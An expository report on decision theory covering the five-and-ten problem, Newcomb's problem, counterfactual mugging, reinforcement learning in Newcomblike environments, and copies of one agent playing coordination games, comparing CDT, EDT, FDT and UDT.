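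### Random exploration, and cutting an act off from its reasons

An agent that learns from experience can keep its output uncertain by acting at random a small fraction of the time, a method called epsilon-exploration. Suppose an agent faces the two bills repeatedly, wrongly believes that the $10 pays nothing, and picks a bill at random in 2% of rounds. It will take the $10 in about 1% of rounds, and the first time it does, it will discover its mistake. From then on it will take the $5 in about 1% of rounds, which costs it an average of 5 cents per round. The agent must not be able to tell beforehand when it is about to explore, or it might treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

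A more serious problem is that an unpredictable act can have different consequences from the same act done regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores in this way applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it thought it could get away with it. The interviewer may not foresee an exploratory theft, or may not think a single random lapse deserves punishment, so stealing could turn out well whenever the agent tries it at random. But if the agent concluded that it should steal regularly, the interviewer would see that in its code and wouldn't hire it. Exploration therefore doesn't teach the agent what it needs to know, which is the consequences of being a program that steals.

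Another approach is to change how the agent supposes an output. Yudkowsky warns that supposing an output is different from observing it, a point he credits to the computer scientist Gary Drescher. With the two bills, if the agent treated a supposed choice as evidence, supposing it took the $5 might suggest that the $10 was counterfeit, and supposing it took the $10 would suggest that it wasn't. Each option would look best on the supposition that the agent takes it, so the agent would have no way to compare them. To avoid this, the agent has to cut the link back to the reasons that would normally lead to an output, but keep the links forward to whatever the output affects.

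CDT already includes a cut of this kind. In the version based on Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, the agent deletes the arrows into its act, sets the act, and follows the arrows out of it. Supposing that it takes the $5 then gives a payoff of 5, and supposing that it takes the $10 gives 10, however certain the agent is about what it will do. This solves the five-and-ten problem. TDT and FDT move the cut from the physical act to the output of the algorithm, so supposing a different output also changes the acts of the agent's duplicates.

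Somebody has to draw the diagram, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory general method for doing so. They point out that an accurate description of a machine would contain transistors, with no single item labelled as its act. They imagine an agent that might overheat because some actions take more computation than others. If the diagram shows the act as one item and cuts it off from the computation behind it, it isn't obvious how to include the heat. Cutting at the algorithm is harder still, because someone would have to recognise the same algorithm in a different programming language, and represent an opponent who matches the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

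People describing these problems rarely notice the difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we look at the problem from outside and can imagine putting a different agent in the same place. By then we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with an agent-shaped hole in it, which solves most of the problem. People also seem to manage when they think about themselves. A woman who knows that she will take the $10 might imagine taking the $5 and think, "I'd have to be blind." This absurd thought is harmless because it makes the worse option look even worse, whereas the agent with the spurious proof has an equally absurd belief about the better option.

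### Whether someone can predict a choice she is still making

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether a person who is deliberating can assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn say that she can't, or at least shouldn't, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek say that she can. Daniel Herrmann reviews the debate in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023).

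Spohn argued in 1977 that the odds at which someone will bet on her own acts don't reveal how likely she thinks those acts are, although her bets on other events often do. Suppose that a woman can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and we offer her tickets that pay out if she takes the $5. Taking the smaller bill costs her $5, so she will buy a ticket and take the $5 only if the ticket pays over $5 more than its price. She will buy one that costs $94 and pays $100, but not one that costs $1 and pays $5. If her bets revealed her probabilities, they would show that she thought herself both at least 94% likely and at most 20% likely to take the $5.

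Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that offering her the ticket changes how likely she is to take the $5, so it can't measure how likely she was to take it before. Rabinowicz also objects that the argument would apply equally to what she does next year, even though philosophers on Spohn's side generally accept that people can forecast their future acts. These replies seem right to me about bets, but they don't refute Levi's main argument.

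In his main argument, Levi supposes that the woman knows she will choose her best option and has worked out that this is the $10. She is then certain she will take the $10, and gives taking the $5 a probability of zero. In Levi's view, an option she is certain she won't take is no longer available to her. That leaves one option, so there is nothing for the principles of rational choice to rule out. To keep those principles useful, she must not assign probabilities to her present options. The agent with the two bills gets into trouble from a similar starting point, since it too knows enough about itself to exclude every option but one.

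Joyce answers by distinguishing two sources of certainty. If an agent is certain that she won't cross a bridge because it has collapsed, crossing isn't an option. If she is certain only because she has decided against it, she could still change her mind, so crossing remains an option. Hájek similarly holds that someone who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. Spohn also objected that probabilities for acts play no role in choice, since a person picks the act she likes best however probable it is. Joyce replies that we need them to explain what it is to see an act as under one's control. On his account, an agent sees an act this way only if she is certain that deciding on it would cause her to perform it.

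In this report's terms, Levi and Spohn don't let a person treat an act as data while she is choosing it, but Joyce and Hájek do. Herrmann criticizes both sides: he thinks Levi and Spohn leave the person's own acts out of her picture of the world, and Joyce and Hájek credit her with a power to do things she is certain won't happen, without support from her beliefs about how the world works. The dispute is also partly about timing. Joyce stresses that a person can be unsure while she deliberates, whereas Levi is concerned with the moment when she has taken everything into account, so both could be right about the stage they have in mind.

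### Control as a match between probability and desirability

Herrmann proposes a test that uses only an agent's own probabilities and preferences to determine whether she takes herself to control something. She does if an alternative becomes more probable to her when she learns something that makes it more desirable.

His example comes from Keats's unfinished poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the god Apollo. He thinks the fight is worthwhile if Apollo is alone, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. He can ask the prophetess Phoebe whether Artemis will join. If Hyperion controls whether he fights, then hearing that Artemis will join should make him certain that he won't. If he assigned the same probability to fighting whatever he heard, he would not be treating the fight as up to him.

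For complete control, Herrmann requires that for each alternative Aₙ there is some possible piece of evidence Eₙ such that

U(Aₙ | Eₙ) > U(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other alternative Aₘ, and P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) = 1

where U is desirability, P is probability, and L(Eₙ) is the event that the agent learns Eₙ. For the act that she would perform by default, Eₙ can be no news at all. There must also be no evidence she could learn that would make an alternative the most desirable without making it certain. The difference between Eₙ and L(Eₙ) matters because Artemis might be coming without Hyperion having heard about it, in which case he might still fight.

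Herrmann also gives a weaker test for an agent who can only try to bring something about. Learning the evidence must make the favoured alternative more probable than it would be if the evidence were merely true, but the alternative needn't become certain. If Nora always carries out her decisions, her umbrella passes the test for complete control, since learning that rain is likely makes carrying it more desirable and also makes it certain that she will. The weather fails even the weaker test, because learning that friends have planned a picnic makes sunshine more desirable to her but no more probable.

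On this account, an agent that already knows everything relevant about the two bills has no decision left to make. If it still has to check whether the $10 is counterfeit, its choice is open. Herrmann also counts unfinished calculations as a source of openness, so an agent still searching for proofs could regard its choice as open too. But standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that met this standard and knew its own code and inputs would be certain of its act from the start. The test also doesn't solve the problem of the spurious proof. In the framework Herrmann uses, an event with a probability of zero has no desirability, so an agent certain to take the $5 couldn't judge how desirable the $10 would be.

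Herrmann accepts that there is never a moment when the agent has taken everything into account and could still, from her own point of view, do something else. He thinks deliberation is possible without such a moment. He acknowledges that someone who believes real choice requires one will find his notion of control too weak.

Herrmann leaves open whether passing the test is enough for control or only necessary. Suppose a guest's host hears all the news she hears and always serves whatever would then suit her best. The dinner passes the test because it tracks desirability from her point of view, though the host decides what to cook. Herrmann suggests that causal probabilities could replace the ordinary conditional ones. This would exclude the dinner, since her hearing the news doesn't cause the host's choice. It would also exclude the act of an exact copy of her that hears the same news, though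 a follower of FDT would count that act as settled by her own decision.

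## A predictor that has already acted

An agent's decision might settle what an exact copy of the agent does without causing it. The decision might also settle a prediction made earlier. Philosophers have argued about such predictions since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb.

Nora enters a room with two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nora knows all this, and that the predictor has usually been right about other people.

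She gets the opaque box either way, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states explicitly in its version of the problem, so she is only deciding whether to take the extra $1,000 as well. If she treats the contents of the opaque box as data, she should take the $1,000, because she then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. But most people who took both boxes left with $1,000, while most who took only the opaque box left with $1,000,000.

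The usual statement of the problem leaves out how the predictor makes its forecasts. The predictor may run Nora's program or look for a trait that correlates with one of the choices.

### Accuracy and dependence

Suppose first that only accuracy matters, and that the predictor is right about people with probability p, whether they take one box or both. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. Taking one box is better if p is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

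The predictor does have to be right both about people who take one box and about people who take two. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two boxes is right 99% of the time, yet everyone who takes one box gets nothing. Isaac Levi argued that the problem has no determinate answer if the predictor is only accurate overall. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) replies that requiring accuracy about each choice is natural, because that is what we mean by a skilled predictor.

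Now suppose that the predictor runs Nora's program with probability q, and otherwise makes a guess that doesn't depend on her choice. Let g be the probability that such a guess is "one box". If Nora's decision settles what her program does wherever it runs, the two options are worth:

One box: 1,000,000[q + (1 − q)g]

Both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − q)g + 1,000

The guess adds the same amount to the expected payoff of each choice, so taking one box is better if q is above 0.001. If the guess is a coin toss, the predictor's accuracy is (1 + q)/2, so a q of 0.001 gives an accuracy of 0.5005, and the two calculations agree.

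They disagree when the accuracy comes from somewhere else. Suppose that half the population carries a gene that inclines people to take one box. Of the carriers, 90% take one box, and of everyone else, 90% take both. The predictor tests people's blood and fills the opaque box for carriers. If 1,000 people play, they get these amounts:

| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| 500 carriers (box full) | 450 people get $1,000,000 | 50 people get $1,001,000 |
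| 500 non-carriers (box empty) | 50 people get nothing | 450 people get $1,000 |

Because the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. But q is zero, and Nora's decision doesn't affect which row she is in. Within each row, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more.

A predictor that ran people's programs 80% of the time and tossed a coin otherwise would also be right 90% of the time, with the same average winnings. Nora therefore can't use success rates and average payouts to tell the two predictors apart. If she reasons as FDT recommends, though, even a slight suspicion that the predictor runs her program is enough reason to take one box. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, taking one box gains her $10,000 on average and costs her $1,000.

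Neal thinks that trait-reading predictors could exist. They would need only today's technology and statistical patterns linking people's choices to traits such as age or grades. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes from them. Near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the person's thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious in the same way as a real one, someone standing in front of the boxes can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and Neal argues that she should then take only one box, even under CDT. If, for instance, she thinks the two are equally likely, taking one box has a half chance of causing the predictor to put $1 million in the box and a half chance of costing her $1,000.

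This only works if the simulated Nora cares how much money the real one gets. It also seems to need a simulation that Nora could mistake for herself. A predictor that proved from an agent's source code what the agent would do might never run anything that has experiences. An FDT agent would still take one box from such a predictor, but a CDT agent would no longer have this reason to. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) covers a wider class of cases, in which the behaviour of parts of the environment, which it calls dependants, is a function of the agent's policy.

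Neal finds that a person may do best by choosing at random if the predictor's simulations sometimes go wrong and it runs several of them to get a more reliable forecast.

### Chewing gum and the tickle defence

The blood-testing predictor case has the same structure as Yudkowsky's gum case, in which a gene influences both the choice and the outcome. Followers of CDT and FDT chew the gum, and they take both boxes from the blood-tester for the same reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim that FDT has an advantage because its followers earn more than CDT's in Newcomb's problem and more than EDT's in a similar case about smoking.

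Nozick asked people who take one box why they would give up a sure gain in Newcomb's problem but not in cases like the gum. Yudkowsky distinguishes the cases by what a follower of CDT would want to resolve beforehand. Such an agent would want to resolve irrevocably to take one box before the predictor examines him, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put in the million. He has no such reason to resolve never to chew gum, since that wouldn't change his genes. By this test, the blood-tester belongs with the gum, because nothing Nora resolves before she gives her blood will change the result.

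EDT appears to recommend taking one box from either predictor, but the tickle defence applies to the blood-tester, as it does to the gum problem. If Nora notices the gene pulling her towards the single box, she takes both. The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a more elaborate version, the meta-tickle defence, for agents who can't detect such a pull. Nora makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, and reconsiders until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that it may never stop changing.

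Eells thought his defence showed that a follower of EDT would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem too. That seems right if the predictor is the blood-tester, but not if it runs Nora's program to the end, because it then forecasts her final choice. If she is at first drawn to both boxes but ends up taking only the opaque one, she still gets the million.

Neal includes this in his conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Nothing a person knows while deliberating, including which way she first leans, should appreciably change how accurate she thinks the predictor is, given what she chooses. If Nora can feel the gene's influence, the blood-tester fails this condition.

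The theories' advice therefore depends on the mechanism:

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor runs the agent's program | Both boxes, unless the agent may be the simulation | One box | One box |
| The predictor reads a gene | Both boxes | One box, or both if the agent notices the gene's pull | Both boxes |
| A gene causes abscesses and a taste for gum | Chew | Abstain, or chew if the agent notices the craving | Chew |

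### Where to put the choice

In 2009, Anna Salamon compared three ways of drawing Newcomb's problem as a causal diagram. In all three, the agent makes the same kind of cut as in Pearl's diagrams, but each diagram uses a different node to represent the agent's choice.

The first item is the physical act. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the agent has to give the prediction the same probability whatever it does, and it takes both boxes. The second is the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and its actions, which Salamon called the agent's innards. If the predictor scanned this circuitry, an arrow runs from it to the prediction, so the agent takes one box. The third is the output of the abstract algorithm that the agent runs. This output affects both the act and any accurate prediction of it, so the agent again takes one box.

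The last two diagrams lead to different choices if the predictor ran the same program on another computer instead of examining this agent. The agent's circuitry then has no effect on the prediction, but the algorithm's output still does. With the blood-tester, all three diagrams lead to taking both boxes, because the gene comes before the algorithm, the circuitry and the act.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the difference in formulas. If U is the payoff, D is the act and Obs is what the agent has observed, the theories assign an act d these values:

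CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]

In CDT, the "do" means that something outside the system sets the act, while EDT only supposes that the agent has learned of the act. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a rule for acting instead of a single act, and it counts everything that follows logically from the rule as one of the rule's effects.

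A follower of EDT can look at how similar people fared, but a follower of CDT needs an experiment that assigns people one box or both at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee. In such an experiment, taking both boxes would earn $1,000 more with either predictor, so the result wouldn't show which one Nora faces. To find that out, the experimenter could teach people to take one box before the predictor examines them. This would fill more boxes if the predictor ran their programs, but it wouldn't change the result of a blood test.

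Wolfgang Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that a causal theorist should take one. Spohn separates the act from the decision situation, which consists of an intention and the beliefs and desires that lead to it. Since neither the prediction nor the act causes the other, something must cause both. Eells had placed this common cause further back, where it could affect the act only through the decision situation. Spohn suggests that the common cause is the decision situation itself. On this view, deciding on one box causes the predictor to put in the million, with no causation backwards in time. Salamon's second diagram puts the choice in roughly the same place.

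Spohn supports this with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. If she puts off deciding until noon, she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to. Spohn replies that the scientist has asked her to decide before midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. He thinks she should decide to drink, and then drink at noon without further thought.

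Spohn doesn't extend this to every correlation. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself were harmless, he would advise someone who wanted to smoke to do so. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person wouldn't have the desire and so wouldn't smoke.

Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn than the toxin puzzle, because Nora may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction. He suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along without thinking about it, much as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. The predictor's success suggests that something already in place largely determines Nora's choice, but it need not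 be a decision. If it is a gene, then she should take both boxes, by Spohn's own reasoning about smoking.

### Paying after the coin has landed

In another version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects Nora to take one box when she sees the money. If she does see it, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, since her choice gives her no new information about what she can already see. FDT has her choose a rule without taking the observation as given, and the best rule is to take one box. She gives up the $1,000 she can see, but people who would have taken it usually find the other box empty.

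Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks Nora for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking Nora for the $100.

Wei Dai turned this into a short computer program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The program takes the coin as its input and starts the agent with $100. On heads, it runs the agent's code S with the input "heads", and subtracts $100 if S pays. On tails, it calls a prediction of what S would do on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. With a perfect predictor, each policy leads to these balances:

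| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The coin is data, and the response to "heads" is part of the program. An agent that follows UDT still counts the tails run after receiving the input "heads", because its answer to that input affects both runs, so it pays. Paying is better even with an imperfect predictor, as long as it makes the predictor more than one percentage point likelier to forecast payment.

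According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, and TDT's answer seems to be undefined. Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the predictor makes such offers repeatedly, but then Nora may get her money back in later rounds.

The obvious objection to paying is that Nora has seen the coin and knows she will lose. Paying leaves her with nothing, while refusing leaves her with $100. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* grants that someone who hears about the offer in advance can give each side of the coin a probability of 0.5, but asks where the 0.5 comes from. By the time Nora is asked to pay, the probability of heads is 1.

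Defenders of paying can reply that the 0.5 in Wei Dai's program is the weight that the agent's goal gives to each run, not Nora's current estimate of how the coin landed, and that seeing the coin doesn't change that weight. Before the toss, Nora would want to be someone who pays, and would bind herself to pay if she could. If she refuses after seeing heads, she is acting on a different goal from the one she started with.

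The objector can accept this and still not care about a run that didn't happen. *Counterfactual mugging*, an entry on GreaterWrong, explains that being updateless benefits the agent in its actual situation in Newcomb's problem, whereas in counterfactual mugging it benefits the agent's other possible selves. So the fact that people who take one box end up richer doesn't show that Nora should pay. UDT can't settle this either, because it takes as given how much the agent cares about each world. The remaining question is whether Nora may stop caring about the tails run once she learns that she isn't in it.

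Whether Nora should pay also depends on which predictors she expects to meet. Another predictor might give $10,000 to people who would have refused the first one. If Nora is certain to meet one of the two, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second is below about 33%. The first predictor could also use a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The case in which it pays out would then be mathematically impossible, and Nora would need a logical counterfactual to evaluate it.

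### Learning about a predictor from rewards alone

So far, the agent has known how the problem works. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error. One example is a self-driving car that tries careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days these are, so they treat the car the same every day, and careful driving looks good. Once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they start cutting them off.

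The agents in the study are value-based learners. They keep an estimate of how much each act pays, and over time they increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In the study's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x with which the agent takes one box, but not how any particular random choice will turn out. It fills the opaque box with probability x. The average payoffs are:

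One box: 10x

Both boxes: 10x + 5

Overall: x(10x) + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it pays 10 per round. But whatever x is, the agent estimates that taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. When x is 0.8, the agent averages 9 per round, but its estimates are 8 for one box and 13 for both, so it takes both boxes more often. When x has fallen to 0.2, it averages only 6.

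Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such a learner keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one where every act it takes is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting could keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

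The result depends on the predictor being unable to foresee the agent's random choices, which then work like the experiment that a follower of CDT would need. If the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. At 90% accuracy and with the original prizes, a learner would average $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, and would learn to take one. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on learners that attach values to whole policies. These learners tend to settle on whichever policy EDT would rate highest.

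Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city it predicts he will be in. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always picks the act with the highest current estimate, apart from occasional random exploration, can't settle on this policy because it never mixes evenly. Softmax learners can mix, because they choose acts with probabilities that rise with the acts' estimated values. In simulations of a version where dying in Aleppo was less bad, they reliably learned to go there two-thirds of the time, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to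 it.

An agent whose policy keeps changing might still take each act a stable share of the time. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner ends up almost always choosing what looks best, it can settle into stable shares of several acts only if each of those acts would earn the same reward when always taken. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns a reward of 10 and always taking both earns 5, so such a learner can't keep alternating in stable proportions. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where the loser loses 10 points and the winner earns 1, simulated agents kept cycling between the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect that the shares never stabilise in this game, but they haven't proved it.

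Learners are also commonly judged by regret, the amount by which their earnings fall short of what another act would have earned. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) rejects this standard for a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that takes one box with probability p earns 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 on average. Average earnings rise from 0.25 when the agent always takes both boxes to 0.75 when it always takes one, but always taking both minimises regret, because it makes the forgone option worth as little as possible.

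In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case expected payoff. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with prizes of 1 and 10, where taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy they tried. But they had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that an agent that evaluates policies will take one box when it knows the problem, but not that it could learn the problem from its rewards.

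## Copies of one agent, with the same and with different information

A predictor that runs Nora's program in effect copies her to find out what she will do. A copy can also have something at stake. Suppose a laboratory scans Nora, makes an exact copy of her, and puts the two in identical rooms, where they play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without communicating. Each cares only about her own payoff. Nothing random happens in either room, so the two have the same thoughts and make the same move.

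If Nora treats her copy's move as data, as CDT does, she should defect, because defecting gets her more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each. If she treats both moves as outputs of one program, the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, so she should cooperate. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating.

David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and she gets another $1,000,000 if the other prisoner leaves her own $1,000 alone. A good way to predict whether one prisoner, Nora, will take the $1,000 is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch what the replica does. The other prisoner is such a replica, whether or not anybody is watching and whether she chooses before or after Nora. So each prisoner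 faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner replaces the predictor. Christoph Schmidt-Petri adds that such predictions are unsurprising because the game is symmetric, so two players who both try to maximise their payoffs will behave alike.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that a case can't be both puzzles. If Nora is sure that her copy will match her, she believes only two outcomes are possible, and a game with only two outcomes isn't a prisoner's dilemma. A follower of CDT can reply that the table shows what would happen under each combination of moves, so Nora can fill in all four cells while being certain that two of them won't occur.

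In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation without assuming that the players are copies. He reasoned that if a problem has one rational answer, all fully rational players will find it and make the same move. Knowing this, each should pick the move that is best if everyone makes it. He called this superrationality and tried it out on 20 friends, who each chose one move to play against all the others, with the payoffs used here in dollars. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each, but everyone would have earned $57 if all 20 had cooperated. The friends were evidently not all running the same program. Even if rational players all make the same move, that move could be to defect. To conclude that they should cooperate, Hofstadter has to compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same move, and CDT rejects that step.

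### The causal theorist's answer

Lewis thought defecting was rational. On his view, Nora can agree that her copy will match her and still think this irrelevant. Two copies who cooperate do well, getting 3 each, because each has a partner who cooperates. But either would have got 5 by defecting, since her move has no effect on the other's.

Nora can't defect while her copy cooperates, but it can still make sense to ask what she would get if she did. If the world is deterministic, every act that a person doesn't perform was impossible given the past, and people still sensibly ask what would have happened. CDT and its rivals differ on what to hold fixed in answering such questions. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes how either method can seem natural, depending on one's mood. It can seem strange to let an act change one's estimate of something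 the act can't affect, but it can also seem obvious that someone working out what she would get from an act should consider only worlds in which she performs it.

If Nora hears about the game before the laboratory scans her, under CDT she should make a binding resolution to cooperate, because the resolution will then cause both moves. Once the copy exists, she has no reason under CDT to make such a resolution. Her uncertainty about which of the two she is doesn't change this. Similar uncertainty gave a follower of CDT a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but only because the simulated Nora cared how much money the real one got. Here, each copy wants money for herself, and defecting gains her 1 or 2 whichever one she is.

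The prisoner's dilemma is a fairly comfortable case for CDT, because defecting is better whatever the copy does. Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, describes a game in which that isn't so:

| | Copy picks 1 | Copy picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nora picks 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Nora picks 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If exact copies play this game, they get 0 each by picking 1 or 1 each by picking 2, so it seems they should pick 2. But as Nora settles on 2, she becomes confident that her copy is settling on it too, and under CDT she should then switch to 1, because picking 1 while the copy picks 2 would get her 2. When she leans towards 1, she should switch back, again under CDT. The two options look equally good to her only if she thinks there is a one-third chance that the copy will pick 1. Nora's trouble comes from treating as data a move that she knows will be the same as her own, and not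 from selfishness, since the players want exactly the same outcomes.

### Whether one copy controls the other

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the case of exact copies decisive against CDT. In his version, a deterministic AI system can either send $1,000,000 to its copy or take $1,000 for itself. Suppose the system follows CDT and starts out 99% sure that the copy will defect. Given the 1% chance that the copy sends it the million, it values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But the copy will make the same choice it does, so it should instead expect $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects.

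Carlsmith thinks this shows that an agent can control things it doesn't cause. If the system wants some words to appear on the whiteboard in its copy's room, light-years away, it only has to write them on its own whiteboard. It can't make the two whiteboards differ. John Leslie (1991) had made a similar point about a universe with two matching halves. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only throw a stone at one in his own, because his double will do the same. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done. He complains that Lewis hinted at such points but didn't accept what they implied.

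Carlsmith connects this kind of control with free will. By the time the system chooses, its earlier state and its program have already fixed what it will do. If it can still choose freely, then it also has some control over what that earlier state was going to lead to. It doesn't change the past, since there was never a different past. But it can't change the future in that sense either, and people don't usually conclude that they have no control over the future.

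In notes to Carlsmith, Nate Soares agreed about cooperating but thought the sense of magic came from using "you" for a single body. If two exact copies have made the same observations, he takes "you" to refer to both until their observations differ. On this reading, each arm moves because of its own brain, and no influence has to cross the space between the copies.

Soares also thinks that people can cooperate in this way if they share only the small part of their minds that makes the decision. He imagines playing a stag hunt with Carlsmith, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after one alone gets nothing. Both men would recognize the kind of game, do the same short calculation and make the same choice. The calculation would determine both choices, without either man controlling the other. If each man instead had to draw a picture that would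 make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, their pictures would probably differ, because they would depend on everything else about the two men.

Carlsmith replied that if a squid-like creature ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, it would still feel to him as though he controlled something else. He asked whether Soares didn't control the output of his own algorithm. Soares answered that the algorithm controls him, since he can't make it recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem. He conceded that someone still torn between decision theories puts more of herself into the choice, which makes her harder to separate from her algorithm.

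Carlsmith suspected that their disagreement was partly about how to talk, and the two recommend the same acts in the copy case. But Soares's way of talking gives clearer answers about agents who are only partly alike. If the program is a short calculation, Nora can expect a stranger who does the same calculation to match her move in the game, but not her handwriting. She still has to decide when two people are doing the same calculation, which is Hanson's old question about what makes two programs the same.

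### Numbered copies

Copies of an agent can have different information. In 2010, Wei Dai described such a case, which his original theory, UDT1, seemed to get wrong. An experimenter copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and nothing otherwise.

The copies run the same program, but their numbers are data. Two possible inputs and two possible outputs make four policies:

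| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

An agent that follows UDT1 doesn't look at this table. Copy 1 asks what would follow if the program returned A on input 1, and what would follow if it returned B. To answer, it needs to know what each supposition implies about copy 2. Wei Dai considers two possibilities:

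1. Returning A on input 1 implies that copy 2 also returns A. By symmetry, returning B implies that copy 2 returns B. Both options then seem to pay nothing, although two of the four policies pay $10.
2. Returning A on input 1 implies that copy 2 returns B, and the reverse. Both options then seem to pay $10, so copy 1 may as well choose the first on the list, which is A. Copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

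In Wei Dai's correction, UDT1.1, the agent compares whole policies and chooses one without using its number, then looks up the action that policy assigns to its number. The two policies that pay $10 are still tied, but both copies break the tie by the same rule, so they choose the same policy, which gives them different actions. If the rule is to take the first winning policy on the list, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

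Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two versions formally. On input X, UDT1 returns the output Y with the highest value of

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and UDT1.1 first finds the policy f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f(X). The first is Wei Dai's original formula in different notation, with M as the probability that his "mathematical intuition" gives to a combination of histories E, and U as its value. X doesn't appear in the second formula, so both copies do exactly the same calculation.

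One participant in the discussion pointed out that whether UDT1 fails here depends on M, and wrote a version of M that makes UDT1 succeed. Vladimir Nesov called this cheating, because one can make UDT1 do anything, including the worst thing, by choosing M to suit the problem.

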